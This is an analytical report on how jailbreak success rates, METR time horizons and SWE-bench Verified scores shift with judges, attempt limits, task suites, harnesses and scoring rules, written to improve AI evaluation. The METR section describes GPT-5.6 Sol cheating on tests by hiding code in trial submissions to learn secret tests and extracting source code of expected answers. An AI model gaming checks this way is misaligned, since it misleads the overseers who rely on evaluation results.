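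*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses. The gap between the two judges' ASRs varied by model, reaching 24%, even though all the models derived from Mistral 7B. It also varied by attack, reaching 25% for some. The responses had no human labels, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate. But no single correction would fit every model, as with the Perspective updates.

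### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for a recovers the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System 1 this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. For System 2 it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating TPR and FPR from a sample of human-labelled responses.

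The correction can also make the estimate less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. It divides by TPR − FPR, which measures how well the judge tells successes from failures, so a small difference magnifies any error in the ASR. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, dividing by 0.10 turns a one-point error in the ASR into a ten-point error in the estimate.

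Measuring the judge's error rates on one model and using them for all saves labelling work, but it can widen a false gap between models. Applying System 1's rates to System 2 gives a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73. System 1's corrected score is 0.50, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found a worse case with real data from two models answering biology exam questions. When both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

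*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four jailbreak judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks and four open models, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, chance-level accuracy means that TPR and FPR are equal, so the correction would divide by zero. But the sample makes the judges look worse than they would in everyday use, because the researchers saved effort by having people label only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The result is best read as a warning about difficult cases, which matter most when an attack seldom really works.

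*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). This removes false positives but doesn't account for successes the judge missed, so it can only lower the ASR.

### When attempts multiply the judge's mistakes

A judge's false positives matter much more when the attacker gets many attempts, because one wrong verdict is enough to mark the whole request as a success. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its failures as successes. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. With 392 attempts, it is 98%. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the inflation smaller, but a judge that looks very accurate on single responses can still be unfit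 for picking the best of hundreds.

Both problems appeared in another experiment, in which Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric 50%. An informal reading of the responses suggested about 42%. If that is roughly right, most of the rise under the rubric was real, meaning that repeated asking got harmful answers out of a model that had refused at first, while more than half of the rise under keyword matching was false. Some of the "successes" under keyword matching were incoherent text.

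How researchers allocate attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, under the rubric, an attack that rewrites the request first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced how many separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the attempt limit does not explain the whole reversal.

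Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand whenever someone introduces a new attack or defence, and suggest that 100 responses would be a manageable number. They also describe problems that remain even with a perfect judge:

- Many studies use few requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Some studies use only 40 or 50 requests.
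- Small technical choices matter. The ASR of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's numbers. Leaving out the model's standing instructions lowered it to 47%.

Some requests are not harmful, a problem Chouldechova and colleagues found in the survey of 17 attacks. They checked its ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers harmless requests gets a higher ASR without being any less safe.

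### What a falling rate across model generations shows

Beyer and colleagues say that researchers' definitions of a successful jailbreak have become stricter over the years, and they rightly welcome this. But stricter judges count fewer successes, so a line drawn through one attack success rate from each year's papers could fall even if models had stayed the same.

Nguyen and colleagues' results can show how large the effect might be. Averaging the eight attacks for each model gives the following ASRs.

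| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B (2023) | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 74% | 18% | 23% |

If a chart scored Llama 2 by keyword matching, as was common in 2023, and Qwen3 by the rubric, ASR would seem to halve in two years, from 45% to 23%. Under the rubric alone, ASR rises from 10% to 23%. The chart would show a fall instead of this 13-point rise because switching from keyword matching to the rubric lowers Llama 2's ASR by 35 points. Different companies made the two models, so the rise does not establish a general trend.

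Two judges can also give opposite trends even when each scores every model. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an attack on Claude Haiku and on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, so the newer model looked less safe. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so the newer model looked safer. The scores alone don't show which model was more resistant, and someone would have to read the responses to find out.

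A change in the attempt limit can hide real progress or create the appearance of it. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.02 for every request and the attacker gets 50 attempts, the ASR is about 64%. If the next model halves p to 0.01 but the testers allow 100 attempts, the ASR is about 63%, so it barely changes even though the risk per attempt has halved. If the testers had instead kept the same model and cut the limit from 50 attempts to 10, the ASR would have dropped from 64% to 18%.

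The attacker is harder to hold constant. Many attacks use a language model to write or revise prompts, and testers tend to switch to a better one when it becomes available. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Claude models using the same panel of judges but a different attacker model for the newest. Franco has not done the rerun that would separate the effect of changing the attacker from the differences between the Claude models.

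Keeping the old attacks also has a drawback. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so the researchers adapt public methods instead of copying them word for word. A falling ASR on a fixed set of old attacks shows that newer models resist those attacks better, but it is much weaker evidence that they will resist the attacks people use next year.

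### Why some comparisons still hold

ASR can still be useful. If one study uses the same requests, attacks, attempt limits and judge for every model, most of these measurement changes disappear. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, as counterarguments to their own position, that even small samples can reveal a large effect and that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed metrics. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the three judges differ widely on which attack is best, but all of them rank Vicuna as the most vulnerable model, followed by Qwen3 and Llama 2.

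There is also some evidence for a real decline. Huang and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. ASR was generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a family, and a change of judge can't explain this because the study used one judge throughout. But newer models may have been trained against these particular attacks, which had all been published already, and the human labels used to check the judge covered only responses from GPT-4o mini. The study also found that some small models had low ASRs because they couldn't follow complicated instructions, so a low ASR doesn't always mean that a model is well protected.

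Using one judge for all models is not quite enough to make their ASRs comparable, because its error rates may differ between models, as they do for Systems 1 and 2. But the formula for a can show which differences in ASR are too large for these errors to explain. Suppose the judge's TPR is between 0.7 and 1 for each model, and its FPR is between 0 and 0.1. An ASR of 60% then means a true rate between 56% and 86%, while an ASR of 10% means a true rate between 0% and 14%. These ranges don't overlap, so the models' true rates differ. ASRs of 30% and 25% would give ranges of 22% to 43% and 17% to 36%, which overlap too much to show which model is safer.

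Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The miss rate was similar for the two models with many successes, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. They conclude that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. This is reasonable for Gemini and Grok but less certain for the Claude and GPT models, because attacks had rarely worked on them in early runs, which left few successes for checking the judge.

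Their headline figure counts "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a risk area such as biology or cybersecurity. The judge produces so few false positives that a useless attack has almost no chance of reaching 75%. But in biology it missed 33% of real successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would not count. In the set designed by an expert, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to 0 on Grok 4.5. The judge was the same, and 10 attacks had reached 75% on the older model, so the newer model probably does resist them better. But the attacks may still work on many of the requests, since an attack that scores 70% is counted the same as one that never succeeds.

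## METR's time horizons after new tasks and new scoring decisions

Safety forecasters also rely on charts of capability, especially one from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that shows the *time horizons* of leading models by release date. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the time the model takes. METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

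In 2026, METR changed the tasks, the harness and the statistical analysis behind the chart. It also tested a model whose time horizon depended almost entirely on how the testers treated cheating.

### From task times to a trend

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, which is twice the first and half the second.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

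Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A fitting program picks the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. With the same horizon and a β of 0.5, the model should reach 80% only on tasks under four minutes.

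METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve. Since the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the two horizons are not independent estimates. METR (2026) notes that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes shallower.

The 50% chance of success at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

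Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, how long the horizon takes to double on the fitted trend.

### Why forecasters use it

Hours of human work have no upper limit and are easier to relate to jobs than most benchmark scores, which are percentages that stop at 100 and have no obvious meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian trace the chart's influence well beyond research. The chart helped start the campaign for slowing AI development, and one AI safety writer has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that shaped climate policy.

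Forecasters use the doubling time directly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compared a doubling time of about 135 days that year with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. It concluded that progress had sped up, though less than the most aggressive scenarios required. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the long-run trend to a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March the leading estimate had already reached about 12 hours.

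Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in dates. Going from a horizon of five hours to one of 160 hours, roughly a working month, takes five doublings. That is 2.7 years at 196 days per doubling, 1.8 years at 131 days and about 1.2 years at 89 days. All three doubling times come from METR's January 2026 version of the chart and differ only in the starting date of the fit.

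### New tasks in January 2026

METR replaced the original TH1 with a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The revisions mostly fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs and tasks that a model could pass by a trick. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR also changed its estimate of how long a person needs, which can change a model's time horizon even if the model's results stay the same.

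METR made the change mainly because it had too few hard tasks. TH1 had 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, too few to measure the best models' time horizons precisely, and TH1.1 has 31. As a result, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the others take.

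METR reran 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been far behind the leaders when they came out. The oldest (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) would have needed large changes to the harness. The effect on the doubling time depended on the period:

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with TH1 figures for the oldest models) |
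| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR described the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress. That slightly understates it, because a doubling time 21% shorter (131 days rather than 165) means growth is 26% faster. At the old rate, the horizon doubles 2.2 times a year, which multiplies it by 4.6. At the new rate, it doubles 2.8 times a year, which multiplies it by 6.9.

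No model had changed. The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose:

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
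| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On TH1, GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times that of the first GPT-4, or 4.7 doublings. On TH1.1, it is 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. The release dates haven't changed, so each doubling takes 21% less time. About half of the 1.2 extra doublings come from GPT-4's horizon falling and half from GPT-5's rising. The close match with METR's fitted figure is partly luck, because the same calculation with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5 shortens the doubling time by only 12%.

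The comparison that makes the full-period figure look stable is weak, because METR could not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their TH1 horizons in both fits. The second fit is therefore a splice, a series that joins scores from two versions of a test without converting one to the scale of the other. Those three models were released much earlier than the rest, so they have the most influence on the slope of the fitted line. If the new tasks had lowered their horizons, as they lowered GPT-4's, the estimated doubling time since 2019 would also have been shorter.

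METR also noted that the new horizons generally fall inside the old 95% intervals. Its own table has at least one exception, the November GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The intervals are also a lenient test, because they describe how far an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the TH1.1 tasks were already in TH1.

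METR considers the new suite better and thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. METR had no fixed rule for choosing tasks that would have kept the mix constant. The better suite is a good reason to prefer a doubling time of 131 days to one of 165 for the period since 2023, but the revision is not evidence that AI progress sped up between the two publications.

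Some readers took the revision as evidence of faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post, called the faster growth the most relevant news in the revision, put the current rate at about tenfold a year, and said this suggested short timelines to human-level AI. Tenfold a year means doubling every 110 days, but the old task suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

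The case for an acceleration is better made by comparing doubling times within one suite. In both the old and new suites, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, so the new tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence is still thin, because fits that start later use fewer models. Comparing the old suite's doubling time of 165 days since 2023 with the new suite's 89 days since 2024 would mix the effect of the later starting date with that of the new tasks and harness. The change of tasks and harness accounts for 20 to 34 days of that 76-day drop, depending on whether one changes the suite or the starting date first.

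### From Vivaria to Inspect

METR also replaced its harness in January. It had run TH1 on Vivaria, software it built itself in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks through both, and three of them on the new tasks through both. It did not have to guess at the effect of either change, because for those three models it had all four combinations:

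| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness hardly matters on the new tasks, which is the main support for METR's view that changing it explains only a small share of the revision. For o3, changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes to the time horizon, and then changing the harness adds 3. Changing the harness first subtracts 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. Both orders add 25 minutes in total, but the harness has a much larger effect in the second.

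In METR's tests of individual scores, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks, so the harness does affect some scores. But only three tasks showed a significant difference between the two systems, no more than chance would produce among so many, and METR found no pattern in the outliers. As for the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. A harness that favoured newer models across the board would have raised both.

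Before OpenAI withdrew the March 2023 GPT-4, METR tested it on the new tasks using Vivaria, the same harness it had used for the model's earlier horizon. A change of harness therefore cannot account for any of the 35% fall in GPT-4's horizon.

Three models are a small sample, and METR chose a fairly simple standard setup for running models. As with ARC-AGI-3, a different pair of harnesses could have produced a much larger gap.

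### The regularization error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction needed no new runs because only the analysis was wrong. The fitting program had included *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme values and is often useful when data are scarce. The penalty grew with β² and pulled every curve towards a shallower slope, and METR concluded that it had no good reason to make the curves shallower.

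A shallower slope (β) can raise a strong model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and lower a weak model's. Suppose a strong model's results mostly come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and it succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. With a β of 1, its horizon is 16 hours. If β falls to 0.8 and the model still succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, its horizon rises to 23 hours. A weak model's results mostly come from tasks longer than its horizon. If it succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks, the same change in β cuts its horizon from 60 seconds to 42.

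The error therefore raised the newest horizons, lowered the oldest and made growth look faster than it was. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The trend changed little, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and TH1.1 shows six and a half doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Losing a third of a doubling lengthens the doubling time by about 5%, or slightly more if GPT-4's horizon also rises. The January comparison of 165 days with 131 predates the correction, but both figures contain the error, so the error cannot explain much of the gap between them.

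The mistake was small, but it drew attention to how much the newest horizons depend on the shape of the logistic curve. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make its slope shallow. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results were strictly better.

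METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. The reasonable ones changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two, and most lowered the 50% figure. The horizons of older models changed less because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than those horizons. The version that best predicted unseen results gave all models the same slope. The choice of tasks had a larger effect than any of these alternatives. It often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and leaving out the few publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

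Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models rose roughly steadily over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

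This may also help explain why the GPT-4 versions' horizons moved so much in January. Both horizons were in a wide range of task lengths where difficulty is nearly flat. A model's success rate changes little across that range, so a slight change in its results greatly shifts the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on the chart need not represent equal gains in ability, especially in 2023 and 2024.

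### When a model cheats

METR's tasks are scored automatically, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Its staff check the runs for cheating with keyword searches, language models and their own reading, and several people review the suspicious ones. By default, METR marks a cheating attempt as a failure.

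The rule made little difference as long as cheating was rare. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on its usual harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

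| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The difference between 11.3 hours and 270 is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, and it comes entirely from a decision about scoring. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It had warned since May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which rules out the second and third figures. Its staff instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

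A single odd point can be left off a chart. A steady rise in cheating would be harder to deal with, because it bends the whole trend. Suppose three models in a row are equally able and succeed on half of their honest attempts at eight-hour tasks. The first never cheats, the second cheats on 10% of attempts and the third on 30%, and the scoring program always falls for it. Working out each horizon from those tasks alone, with a β of 1, gives

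| Share of attempts with cheating | Counted as failures | Left out | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 6.5 hours | 8 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 30% | 4.3 hours | 8 hours | 14.9 hours |

Under the standard rule, ability appears to fall by almost half, and if cheating counts as success, it appears to almost double. The real curves of recent models are shallower than this, which makes the spread wider. Conversely, if a company trains its next model not to cheat, the horizon rises under the standard rule, which looks like a gain in capability even if the model has learned nothing else.

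Leaving the runs out gives the right answer in this example only because the imaginary models cheat at random. Real models may well cheat most on tasks they cannot do. Suppose a model can solve 50 tasks out of 100 and cheats on 30 of the other 50. Counting those 30 as failures gives the correct score of 50%. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 70, or 71%, because all the excluded tasks are ones the model could not solve. If the model instead cheats on 30 of the tasks it could have solved properly, the standard rule of counting cheating as failure gives 20%, and counting it as success gives the correct 50%. Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it could not cheat.

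Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts also removed all of its data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for estimating a horizon of many hours. As a result, the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours.

The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is still the most defensible for a published trend, because cheating does not complete the work. It tends to underestimate what a model could do if it tried honestly. It also depends on detection, since an attempt that nobody flags counts as a success. If reviewers get better at spotting cheating from year to year, newer models will lose passes that older ones kept, and the results will be comparable only if the old runs are reviewed again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the cheating rate, so even a small change in the harness could affect the measured horizon.

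Chart makers can avoid part of the problem by publishing the cheating rate and all three estimates. The estimates would presumably be close together for most earlier models, which would be useful to know.

### The update and the reanalysis of November 2026

By autumn, TH1.1 had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses a new set of tasks, TH2, and finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The additions include tasks far longer than any in the original suite and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

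A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. TH1.1's doubling time is 131 days measured since 2023 and 89 days measured since 2024, so the 110-day figure can look like an acceleration or a slowdown depending on which of these a reader compares it with. To tell which it is, an analyst has to fit a trend on each suite using the same models over the same months, which requires enough models with a time horizon on both suites. Linking the two suites would also require these models.

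The new mix of tasks matters as much as their length. METR's earlier work found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. The November tests gave similar results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the open-ended tasks added to a suite are mostly long ones, the newest models will have shorter horizons than they would on a suite of long but tidy programming tasks, and the trend will look flatter.

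Nine days later, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human completion times as uncertain rather than exact. METR's average for each task excludes people who failed and may rest on very few attempts, and METR uses an estimate for tasks nobody completed. The reanalysis accounted for these uncertainties when calculating the time horizons and doubling times.

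The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A little algebra shows why the two behave so differently. Suppose that every human time is too short by the same factor k. Each horizon should then be k times as long, and on a logarithmic scale

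log(k·h) = log k + log h

If an error multiplies the length of every task by the same factor k, every point on the log-scale chart moves up by log k. The slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same however large the error is.

An error that grows with task length can change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and the published data cannot rule this out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too low compared with those for short tasks. Suppose measured horizons rose from 4 minutes to 4 hours, or 5.9 doublings, but an ordinary professional would have needed twice as long on the longest tasks. The true rise would then be to 8 hours, or 6.9 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 14% shorter than the measured one.

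The times listed for the long tasks may also be too high. METR found that 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The largest values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so some tasks listed at 20 hours are probably shorter. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15% and hardly affects older ones. Another method suggested lowering the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but its results were consistent with anything from zero to 60%. These corrections would lengthen the doubling time, while the one for stronger testers would shorten it. Timing more people on the long tasks would reduce the uncertainty more than further statistical analysis.

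The January swap of tasks and harness changed the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, twice as much as any of the November adjustments to the human times. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. A statistical check that keeps the same tasks throughout does not account for that uncertainty.

Horizons rose rapidly between 2023 and 2025 even after allowing for these measurement changes. The TH1.1 interval for the March 2023 GPT-4 tops out at 6.9 minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 starts at 170 minutes. The smallest rise these intervals allow is therefore about 25-fold in under three years, or a doubling about every seven months. No change of harness, curve or human timing is nearly large enough to cancel this rise, though it applies to self-contained software tasks that a program can mark.

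A faster pace since about 2024 is likely but less secure, because it appears on both TH1 and TH1.1 but depends on a small number of models. Forecasters would do better to use a range of roughly three to five months per doubling than any single published figure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the TH1.1 data and found that they matched the past equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

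The horizons of individual recent models are much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours also depends on how cheating is scored. These estimates are too uncertain to show which model is more capable, or whether the leading models improved in the months between them.

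## SWE-bench Verified and the effect of leaked or faulty test items

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming benchmark, in 2024 to help judge how far models could work on their own. It was made for the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Unlike most of METR's tasks, the benchmark is public, answers included, so models can learn the answers in training, which raises their scores. Some of its tests also reject correct work, which lowers scores. A chart of the scores can therefore overstate or understate what models can do.

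### How the benchmark works and how its scores rose

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that people reported on GitHub in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the project's programmers fixed the problem, and writes its own fix, called a patch. The patch has to pass two sets of automated tests that the model never sees. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

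Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI removed any task that at least one reviewer seriously objected to, which eliminated 68.3% of them. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o, run with a harness called Agentless, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified tasks. The model was the same, so the 17-point rise came from the change in measurement. The new set contained more easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

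The harness had an even larger effect early on. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

| Date | Score on Verified | Model and harness | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o with Agentless | 500 |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | Best score at the time, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
| October 2025 | 78.8% | Doubao-Seed with TRAE, top of the public leaderboard | 500 |
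| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best score at the time, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview at maximum effort, average of five runs | 500 |

The number of tasks also varied. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their systems. Later Claude models were tested on all 500. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. The real effect is probably much smaller, since Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks itself and found that doing so would change GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points.

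In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. It reran the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart, so the chart didn't join scores from two different setups. On one of its leaderboards, the SWE-bench team instead uses the same simple harness for every model, numbers the harness versions and avoids tuning it for higher scores.

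### OpenAI's audit

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to faulty tests and leaked answers.

To look for faulty tests, the company picked the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

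- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the task description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task did not ask for. One task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests cover three.
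- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not pass consistently, and equals about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Few of the other 362 tasks are likely to have tests that reject correct patches, since o3 passed them consistently.

OpenAI first suspected leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

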